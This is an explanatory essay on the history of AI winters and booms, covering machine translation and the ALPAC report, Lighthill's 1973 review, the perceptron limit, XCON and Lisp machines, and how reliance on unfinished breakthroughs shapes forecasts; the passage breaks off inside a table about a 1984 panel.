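# Past AI Winters, the Present AI Boom, and What Slow Scientific Progress Would Do to the Forecasts

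## What an AI winter is and how forecasts depend on breakthroughs

An AI winter is a long decline in funding for and interest in artificial intelligence after researchers and companies have failed to deliver what they promised. The name plays on "nuclear winter", and a 1984 conference panel popularized it. Histories usually list two winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began around 1987, with estimates of its length ranging from six years to two decades. Since about 2012 AI has been in a boom based on deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. By late 2026 investors were wondering whether the boom was over.

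On 20 November 2026 shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 14%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3%. Nvidia's shares were then 47.5% below their 6 October peak, as Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). But on the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

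Two weeks later, AI shares were falling again. The Associated Press, in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain for the week* (2026), described the underlying worry as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. That worry is compatible with the proof, since a system can settle a 167-year-old conjecture and still earn its owner less than it cost to build.

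### Money, research, abilities and the economy

Words like "hype" and "progress" can refer to four different things: funding for AI, the amount of research, what the systems can do, and their effect on the economy. Funding pays for researchers and computers, researchers build better systems, and better systems sometimes raise output. But each of the four has at some point changed without the others.

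In the 1970s the US and British governments gave less money to the best-known AI laboratories, and many accounts call this the first winter. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh checked that claim against the membership figures of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than the society as a whole. Haigh argues that the big contracts had gone only to a few elite laboratories, whose people later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, while AI was spreading through ordinary universities that had never had such contracts. Membership is a rough measure, since joining a society is much easier than getting a grant, and Haigh offers it only as a first step. But it does show that interest in AI grew while the famous laboratories were short of money.

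Nobody disputes the next slump, which Haigh calls the real AI winter in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Investors stopped backing AI start-ups, grants became harder to win, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. The decline may have been mostly American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI systems kept improving during the slump. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024) reports that machines for reading handwritten digits went into commercial cheque processing in 1996, and that by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could take dictation.

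Companies also kept using AI techniques after funding fell. During the 1980s boom, vendors sold expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules based on interviews with human experts. When the label became embarrassing, companies continued with the same basic idea but called it "business logic", so a count of only what firms bought as AI would have missed it.

Research can also look healthy for years after its funding is cut. In *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for language researchers who talk to journalists, Wilson (2025) relays computer scientist James Hendler's argument that US government funding cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to harm research because projects that had already been approved ran their course.

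A good demonstration can mislead people about what an AI system can do. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU answered typed English questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, and students read its dialogue for decades. Winograd later said that the dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program was never robust, even within its tiny world. The Riemann proof is a very different sort of evidence, because dozens of people compiled the code themselves and several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the result.

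Even so, an ability of this kind may do nothing for the economy, at least for a while. Some philosophers also doubt that it does much for mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs have given none. This objection concerns the value of the proofs to readers and doesn't count against the machine's ability.

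Whether another winter is coming therefore depends on the measure. For abilities, the answer in late 2026 is plainly no, since AI systems have been settling well-known open problems since May. For research, it is too early to say. If Hendler's lag still holds, a cut made now would take years to show, although a company can cancel a project much faster than a government grant runs out. Investors are arguing about the economic effect, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly behind its own revenue targets for the last quarter of the year.

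A fall in share prices is easy to confuse with a fall in investment. A share price is what investors will pay each other for a piece of a company, so a drop doesn't automatically cut research budgets, though it does make new money harder to raise. Nvidia's 47.5% fall in share price therefore measures something different from the 50% fall in investment that the researcher Erich Grunewald proposed as the threshold for a winter. Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue outlook that same week because of strong demand for its chips, and part of the fall in its share price had to do with a scandal around its chief executive.

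The market research firm Gartner draws a "hype cycle", in which expectations for a new technology climb to a peak, drop into a trough and then recover to a plateau as people find real uses for it. The cycle is a weak predictor because the drop looks the same whether or not the technology will recover.

### What a forecast takes for granted

AI winters follow failed promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Optimism alone doesn't explain his error because, as Haigh points out, people in those years were also too optimistic about computer graphics and databases, and those predictions eventually came true. A plausible reason for the difference is that graphics mostly needed faster computers and steady engineering, whereas Simon's prediction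 depended on methods that nobody had.

A breakthrough, in this sense, is an advance that a forecast depends on but that does not yet exist at the time of the forecast. One that matters a great deal in the later history of AI concerns how machines learn. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Bell Labs trained neural networks this way from the mid-1980s, using images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Each image was labelled with the digit it showed, and training adjusted the network until its answers matched the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program has only raw data, without human labels. *Between the Booms* recounts how IBM's speech researchers did this with 100 million words of legal documents left over from the company's defence against antitrust cases. Their program estimated how likely each word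 was to follow another, which helped it guess which word a speaker had probably said. Labelling takes human labour and raw text costs very little, so a general method of learning without labels would be very valuable.

A forecast that relies on a breakthrough really contains two forecasts, one for the world where the breakthrough comes and one for the world where it doesn't. If p is the probability that it comes in time, then

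expected effect = p × (effect with it) + (1 − p) × (effect without it).

Suppose an economist predicts that AI will raise a country's output by 10% over twenty years. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The prediction depends on three things that do not yet exist: cheap general-purpose robots, models that keep learning on the job, and a reliable way to catch the models' mistakes. The economist gives each a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%, so at least one will probably be missing even though each is likely.

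Now suppose that without all three advances the gain is 2%, from the spread of existing technology. The expected gain is 0.343 × 10% + 0.657 × 2%, or about 4.7%, which is less than half the headline figure. In this example, though, the country gets either 10% or 2%, never 4.7%, and 2% is nearly twice as likely. A more careful version would include the cases where only one or two of the advances arrive, since those might still be worth something.

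Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts can be put in these terms. Someone who calls the 10% figure hype may believe that p is low, or that the gain would be smaller even with all three advances. An optimist may reply that the gain without them is larger than people think. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may have no bearing on the others.

The first of two standard objections to multiplying probabilities like this is that the advances may not be independent. If the robots arrive, it may be because AI research in general has gone well, which would make the other two advances more likely too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stages at even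 odds each multiply to just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of what probably went wrong. For each later stage, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which Trump has already passed every earlier stage, and update on that. A Trump who had survived the first three stages would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was assessing in August.

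The multiplication itself is fine, provided that each number is conditional on the ones before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

How much this matters depends on how strongly the advances are linked. If the first has a 70% chance, the second 90% once the first has come, and the third 90% once both have, the chance of all three is 57%, instead of the 34% it would be if they were independent. If the three always arrive together or not at all, it is 70%. Success with one advance could also make the others less likely, for example by drawing money and people away from them, and in the worst case the chance of all three drops to 10%. A forecaster who gives only a 70% chance for each advance therefore leaves out something important, because the chance of all three could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

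The other objection is that people may reach the goal by a route that nobody put on the list, as happened with speech recognition. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that nearly all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge, because a machine was thought to need to know a good deal about the world to sort out an ambiguous sentence. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have listed "a way to write down everyday knowledge for a computer" as a required advance. Systematic efforts to do that have failed, and Haigh remarks that by this logic the world would still be waiting for usable speech recognition, which IBM achieved using word statistics instead.

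In the invented example, a 30% chance of some unlisted route working if the listed one fails would raise the total from 34% to about 54%. But this objection is easy to abuse, because "something else might turn up" is true of any goal and doesn't help in choosing between 30% and 3%. Lists leave out obstacles as well as routes. If the list missed one more required advance with a 70% chance of happening, the original 34% would fall to 24%.

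### Two ways to be pessimistic about science

The formula's result depends mostly on p, and the value one gives p depends on one's view of scientific progress in general. Pessimists about science tend to mean one of two things, which have quite different consequences.

Some think that progress continues but takes more and more effort. The rate of progress in a field equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, which is the progress each unit of effort yields. If productivity halves, the field needs twice the effort to keep its pace. On this view, a breakthrough depends mainly on time and funding. If a forecast assumes one, the breakthrough is likely to come later than predicted rather than never. A long fall in funding directly slows progress, because the field needs growing effort to keep progress steady.

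Others think that a needed idea may never come. Funding is a poor guide to whether it will, because a government can double the number of people working on a problem without knowing whether they are close to an answer, or whether the kind of answer they are looking for exists. A forecast that depends on such an idea may never come true. Past rates of progress are weak evidence about p, because they come from problems that people solved.

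Neural networks have faced both difficulties. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removed the limit, but the field lacked a good method for working out how each weight should change during training, and it was not obvious that anyone would find one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a working method called back-propagation. Hinton had trained partly in AI, but Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and mainstream AI textbooks of the time had dropped neural networks altogether, so the boom in AI funding contributed little to this advance. After that, the obstacle was mostly the huge amount of computing power and training data that back-propagation needed. Apart from successes like digit reading, neural networks stayed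 marginal until the 2010s.

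## Machine translation and the Lighthill report, 1954 to 1980

Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would soon be able to do every job in an organisation came with a view of who would go first. Simon thought programs would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information "within the next decade". Machines would take over the work of scientists and executives, and a larger share of people would end up as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers", in the passage that Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. (A mahout is an elephant driver.)

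Simon had already made bolder short-term promises. In 1958 he and his collaborator Allen Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to warn the country's leaders about something only a decade away. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that these predictions helped persuade ARPA, the US Defense Department's new research agency, to fund AI far more generously than anyone had before.

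ARPA funded well-connected laboratories without competitive review or fixed deliverables. AI had almost nothing to sell, so the field depended on convincing a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

### Why a dictionary is not enough

Machine translation was the first area where US officials lost patience. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed them a program that translated simple Russian sentences into good English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." The long-term goal was technical translations that read as if an American scientist had written them.

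Ordinary scientific prose proved much harder to translate. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the official review of the field, reprints several machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. Where the article refers to cells of different tissues, the US Air Force's system printed "cages of different fabrics". The Russian word *kletka* means both cell and cage, and *tkan* means both tissue and fabric, so a program that looks up both words has four readings to choose from.

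Grammar can't show which reading is correct, because all four have the same structure. A biology dictionary that translates *kletka* only as "cell" would fix this sentence but fail on a paper about laboratory mice, which live in cages. The programmer could add a rule that *kletka* means "cell" whenever *tkan* follows it. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, and sometimes the clue appears three sentences earlier.

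Another company's system printed all the options instead of choosing one, so its list of plants included peas, "onion/bow" and the pine tree. This leaves the reader to choose the right meanings. A sentence with ten ambiguous words, each with two meanings, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions.

Better grammar rules made the prospects for machine translation look worse. In the mid-1950s most linguists believed that ordinary sentences usually had only one grammatical structure. When researchers gave computers reasonable grammars and asked for every analysis the rules allowed, many sentences turned out to have several. People don't notice the extra ones because they know what the sentence is about. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, concluded in 1964 that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", and that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text.

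Word meanings were only part of the problem. In four machine-translated articles that IBM checked, multiple meanings and ambiguities accounted for 458 of 1,252 corrections, or about 37%. In a larger count of 7,573 corrections to the Air Force system's output, missing words were the biggest category, and more than half of those were articles like "the", which Russian doesn't have.

### What ALPAC measured

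The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

One member, the psychologist John Carroll, tested translation quality using 144 sentences from a Russian book, each in six English translations, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian scored them for clarity on a nine-point scale, and none saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, while the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant the reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. Eighteen readers of scientific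 Russian ranked the translations in much the same way.

Bad translations might still be worth having if they were cheap enough. ALPAC tested this with a formula for the money saved per 1,000 Russian words:

saving = (human cost − machine cost) − (hourly pay × number of readers × extra reading time).

For 1,000 words, the cheapest government service charged about $21.60 and the raw machine version cost $7.63. ALPAC assumed that a reader's time cost $10 an hour and that machine output took twice as long to read, an extra 0.08 hours. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents for each reader, so machine translation costs more overall once there are 18 readers. One agency sent out 175 copies of most of its translations. If somebody read each copy, the loss would be about $126.

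The reading time is the weakest figure in this calculation. It came from Carroll's experiment, but a separate study found that physics readers were only 21% slower with raw machine output. With that figure, the break-even point moves to between 65 and 85 readers. Machine translation would still be the worse choice at 175 readers, although some of the copies sent out may go unread. The physics readers also scored 29% lower on comprehension, which the formula leaves out.

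Machine translations corrected by people cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for translations from outside contractors. There was also no shortage of translators. The cheapest translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its use to translators, and Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. It also wanted practical help for human translators. In a West German trial, translators took 66% longer on average when they worked without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text.

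In *ALPAC*, the linguist Hutchins (1996) thinks the ALPAC committee was right that machine translation was poor but unfair in some of its comparisons. It compared the polished 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, built for a small set of sentences, with general systems translating text they had not been prepared for. Two of those systems were still prototypes. The committee also considered only the US government's need to read Russian and ignored what businesses might want. Its figure of $20 million spent on machine translation included computer equipment and loosely related linguistics, and Hutchins puts the real amount nearer $12 or $13 million.

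After the ALPAC report, substantial US government funding stopped for about twenty years. A few projects survived, at Wayne State University until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. But the decline had begun before the report. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended their projects in 1962, Harvard followed in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. ALPAC ended a programme that was already shrinking and made it embarrassing to start a new one. Researchers had also made little technical progress, and Locke wrote in *Machine Translation* (1975) that computers still could not predict meaning.

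### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill called it a highly personal view, formed after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He sorted AI into three categories.

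| Category | Aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Machines that replace people at specific tasks | Respectable progress, but frequent disappointments |
| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models that help explain brains and behaviour | Respectable progress, worth supporting as biology and psychology |
| B, the bridge, or building robots | Devices that mimic human abilities and link A with C | Even more disappointing, with no good case for the work |

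Within category A, Lighthill thought machines had become good at reading printed characters, but he called progress in speech recognition and translation very disappointing. The distinction between A and C mattered for funding because an engineer automating a factory and a biologist modelling the visual cortex had little in common. If category B failed, there was no reason to fund AI as a single field. Lighthill praised one piece of category B work, Winograd's blocks program SHRDLU, but cautioned against generalising from a single success.

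Lighthill's main technical complaint was combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer. A program that plans ten steps, with ten choices at each, faces 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second will get through them in under three hours. With fifteen steps there are 10¹⁵ paths, and the same computer needs about 32 years. A machine ten times faster lets the program look only one step further ahead in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought faster computers would not save programs for proving theorems.

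The problem is far worse in chess, where about 35 legal moves per turn over a game of 80 turns give roughly 10¹²³ possible games. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that a sensible opponent would never allow, but even in the best case it leaves about 10⁶¹. A program can stop looking after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, but somebody has to supply a good way to estimate that. Lighthill's objection was strongest against general methods that were supposed to work without such detailed knowledge of each problem.

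### The replies, and why the council wanted a report

The council published Lighthill's survey with several replies. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, accepted that AI was mainly valuable for explaining human thought, but objected that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He argued that writing a working program forces researchers to make their theory of thinking precise enough to test.

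Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was the most important centre for AI in Britain, opposed the report most strongly. He complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few experts abroad. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked Lighthill's categories. He wrote that anyone who took them seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". McCarthy and other researchers thought they were studying intelligence in general, whether in brains or machines, and Lighthill's scheme had no natural place for that.

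The categories may have come partly from Michie. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, points out that Michie had drawn a similar map in 1964, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar also found that the research council steered Lighthill before he started, although the report was presented as independent. Lighthill had his own reason to dislike category B, because he believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems.

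Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The laboratory was certainly causing the council trouble, with bitter internal disputes and pressure to buy an expensive American computer. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill said that his report had helped Edinburgh carry on its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that he approved of the outcome, but it is weaker evidence of what the council intended in 1971, because he wrote it ten years later.

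Bias in how the report was commissioned is a good reason to distrust Lighthill's judgement that robot research had no future, but it doesn't affect his point about combinatorial explosion, which anyone can check by hand.

### The perceptron and other formal limits

Minsky and Papert's 1969 critique of neural networks was also mathematical. Their target was the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights that Frank Rosenblatt had developed with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

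- both inputs 0: b < 0
- only the first is 1: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second is 1: w₂ + b > 0
- both inputs 1: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so such a perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right, however long it is trained.

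An extra layer easily solves the problem, so the proof ruled out only the design without one. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output is yes when only the first unit responds.

In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) treat this proof and combinatorial explosion as examples of a wider pattern. They distinguish limits on what a system can represent, how much calculation it needs, and how much data it needs to learn reliably. They consider an approach fragile when at least two of these limits apply at once. They say the theorems didn't cause the winters by themselves.

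This is a better explanation of why the technology stalled than of why the funding stopped. One of their central results, that training even a tiny neural network can be intractable in the worst case, dates from 1992, so it can't have influenced funders in 1973. The argument about data is weaker still. By their rough estimate, a network with 10,000 weights would have needed about 32 million labelled examples for a useful guarantee of accuracy, far more than anyone had in the 1980s. But they also note that the classical guarantees are almost uninformative about today's deep networks, which work anyway, so a network can evidently learn without one.

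The limits on search were arguably more important historically. During the 1970s AI researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to planning, reasoning and game playing, and kept finding problems that no known method could solve without explosive growth in computation in the worst case. Those results weakened the hope that one general method would solve everything.

### Whether there was a first winter

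In the usual story, researchers overpromised and their sponsors punished them. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered colleagues caught up in "increasing exaggeration". They couldn't promise less in a new proposal than they had in the last one, so they promised more. ARPA eventually cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing".

Haigh doesn't deny that elite laboratories suffered, but he objects to calling the period a winter for the whole field. Membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, nearly tripled in the five years after Lighthill's report. It grew about 23% a year, compared with about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973, and by 1978 one in eleven of the association's members belonged to it. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded their own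 national association. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, though this measure doesn't distinguish criticism of AI from praise.

None of this measures funding, and Haigh has no series for total AI funding. He does give another reason why the elite laboratories lost some of their money. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Basic research increasingly became the responsibility of the National Science Foundation, and ARPA attached more conditions to its remaining grants.

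The law and the broken promises could easily have worked together, since a laboratory with a record of missed targets would find it harder to prove that it was useful to the military. The best way to separate their effects would be to compare AI with other basic research that ARPA supported. If the law was the main cause, the other fields should have lost about as much funding. Garvey dates ARPA's first cuts to the start of the decade, before the law and the publication of Lighthill's report, so neither probably explains how the cuts began.

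"AI winter" fairly describes American machine translation after 1966, which lost its funding and its reputation. It also roughly fits British AI, where the research council and much of the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade, until a new national programme in the early 1980s. SIGART's figures can't rule that out because they come from an American society. For AI as a whole, Haigh's argument is stronger, because interest was growing quickly and a boom in expert systems soon followed.

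### What the promises were waiting for

Machine translation needed a way to choose meanings from context. ALPAC hoped that linguistics would eventually provide the missing knowledge, but the solution came decades later from language models that learned from huge amounts of text. Yngve was convinced, correctly, that fully automatic translation would come, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon. In the meantime, poor translation had some uses, and Georgetown had installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy.

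Keeping the chess promise required a way around exhaustive search. Selective search and much faster computers were enough, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late. If "important" means something like the Riemann hypothesis, the promised theorem came in November 2026, when Alpöge proved it with Claude.

In 1986, back-propagation gave neural networks the training method they had lacked, but networks with many layers remained hard to train. The correction signal tended to shrink as it passed back through the network, so the earliest layers barely learned. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar credit the later progress partly to simpler activation functions, which let the signal through, and to better rules for choosing the starting weights, published in 2010 and 2015.

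For Simon's forecast to come true, machines needed all of this and more, since doing every job in an organisation requires handling language, planning, physical work and any other task that arises. His deadline passed in 1985, and in late 2026 machines still cannot do every job.

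## Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

By 1985, Simon's deadline for a machine that could do every job, AI companies were selling expert systems, each of which did one task that a few specialists knew well, such as diagnosing blood infections or configuring a computer. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor often called the father of expert systems, insisted that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

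The approach also offered a way around the combinatorial explosion Lighthill had described. A program with enough knowledge of its task to pick a good step every time wouldn't need to search through the alternatives.

### How an expert system reasons

An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, the general program that applies them. Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote draft rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change.

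The best-known expert system worked out how to assemble VAX minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Its author, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, called it R1, and Digital called it XCON. Customers could choose from about 400 parts, so most orders were one of a kind, and some left out parts that the computer needed. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives two of the program's rules in English. Rule 2 below shortens one of them, and rules 1 and 3 are made up in the same style.

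1. If the order has a dual-port disk drive but only one controller of the right type, add a second controller.
2. If a dual-port disk drive is unassigned, and two controllers of the right type have no devices, assign the drive to both controllers.
3. If a controller has a drive but no slot, and a slot is free, put the controller in that slot.

Suppose a customer orders a dual-port drive and one controller. Only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a second controller to its list of facts about the order. The conditions of rule 2 are now true, so the engine assigns the drive to both controllers. Rule 3 then applies to each controller in turn. After that no rule applies, and the engine stops. The programmer never wrote down this sequence of steps, because it follows from the conditions in the rules.

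A real order had about 90 components and took roughly 1,000 steps. On average, three rules could come next at each step, which makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, possible paths. But XCON usually followed one path without backtracking. Its rules contained enough knowledge to rule out bad steps in advance, which gave Feigenbaum's side an answer to Lighthill for this one task.

### What XCON cost to keep

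The 1980 version had 480 rules about configuring computers and another 292 for more general purposes. Digital had tested the program on 50 orders the previous autumn. It made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at Digital expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that the reports fell into five groups of roughly equal size, two of which were bad input data and false alarms. If each order had at most one problem, removing those two groups leaves about 24% of orders with a fault in the rules or the parts database.

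Programmers usually fixed problems with XCON by adding rules. The first prototype had about 250 and could configure simple orders correctly. Five months later it had about 750, and McDermott was surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Some of these situations had little to do with computers. XCON automatically added any parts missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. Factory staff complained because they normally assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. So the programmers added about 50 rules to make XCON configure incomplete orders a second time without the extra parts.

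Feigenbaum's figure of a few hundred rules was about right for the easy orders, but XCON had 2,500 rules by the time Polit described Digital's experience from the inside in *R1 And Beyond*. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day.

Changing a rule was hard because the change could affect other rules. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules, so XCON's original 480 configuration rules formed 114,960 pairs that could in principle interact.

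Suppose a programmer adds a fourth rule to the example above: if a controller has a drive but no slot, a slot is free *and* the cabinet is an old model, use the last slot. On an old cabinet, rules 3 and 4 both apply. XCON's engine chooses the rule that matches more facts, on the assumption that somebody wrote it for a special case, so it uses rule 4. A year later, another programmer corrects a mistake in rule 3 and can't understand why old cabinets still come out wrong, because nothing in rule 3 mentions rule 4.

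The number of pairs is an upper limit on the number of interactions, since most pairs of rules never interact. If an average of three rules can follow each rule, 480 rules have only about 1,440 direct links. But a rule can also change a fact that matters hundreds of steps later, and the programmer doesn't know in advance which pairs are safe. Between 1980 and 1987, the number of rules grew eightfold, from 772 to 6,200, while the number of pairs grew about 65-fold. The difficulty of maintenance probably grew by a factor between those two.

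McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in 1980 and cut it to about 500 rules, but by December it was back up to 850.

XCON still paid off for Digital. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure of $25 million, and an accuracy of 95 to 98% over the 80,000 orders processed by 1986. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems and their infrastructure, according to *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by the company's own team cited in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. If each of them cost $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the bill was about $9 million, well below either estimate of the savings.

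It was a bad guide for other companies, though. Digital started its maintenance group with 12 people, or $1.8 million a year at the same guessed cost, and few companies had a bottleneck that expensive. McDermott also thought he had been lucky in his choice of task. He had nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer rules for combining them. If he had, he wrote, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

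### Public money and special computers

In 1981 Japan's government, universities and companies began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government paid for a huge programme of expert systems. He had a stake in this, since he co-founded three AI companies.

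Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s, judges that the fears of Japanese superiority were unfounded. She also cites J. Marshall Unger's argument that Japan mainly wanted computers that could cope with its writing system, which Western machines handled badly. But the fears influenced politicians. Britain launched the Alvey programme, Europe launched ESPRIT, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative.

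DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress with promises of military uses, and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers improved, so it paid for better computers too.

DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. The speech recognition work went well, and the vehicle research DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon was useful to later projects. But the agency's leaders quietly let the initiative lapse and moved their computing money to high-performance numerical work. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, so disappointing technology wasn't the only reason for the retreat.

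Companies also spent heavily on expert systems, with typical estimates of about $1 billion in 1985 alone (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). Some of the money went on special computers. Most AI programs were written in the programming language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines, so researchers at MIT had designed a computer for it. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) began selling versions in the early 1980s.

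By 1986 Lisp machines were a $200 million market, and Symbolics had 58% of it. Then workstations from companies like Sun caught up. A Symbolics machine was still much nicer to program, but it cost about twice as much as a Sun running Lisp software, even though Symbolics had cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Sun could spread its development costs over a far bigger market. LMI, which had raised $40 million from investors, went bankrupt in 1987. Texas Instruments stopped making its Lisp machine in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Bad decisions made things worse. In 1986, for example, Symbolics signed ten-year office leases for staff it never hired.

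The Lisp machine makers failed because ordinary computers were improving so quickly. Strategic Computing had depended on that same improvement, yet its land vehicle still didn't work after the better hardware came. The computers of 1987 were much too slow for the job, but when far faster ones arrived, the biggest gains came from neural networks, which were not among the methods DARPA had assumed were ready.

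### Checking the worst case

In 1984, while funding was still plentiful, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, the McDermott associated with XCON. Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years later, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". He didn't think it was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

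| The worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail to roll | Mostly right. DARPA dropped its vehicle in 1987 and changed direction, though the speech work succeeded |
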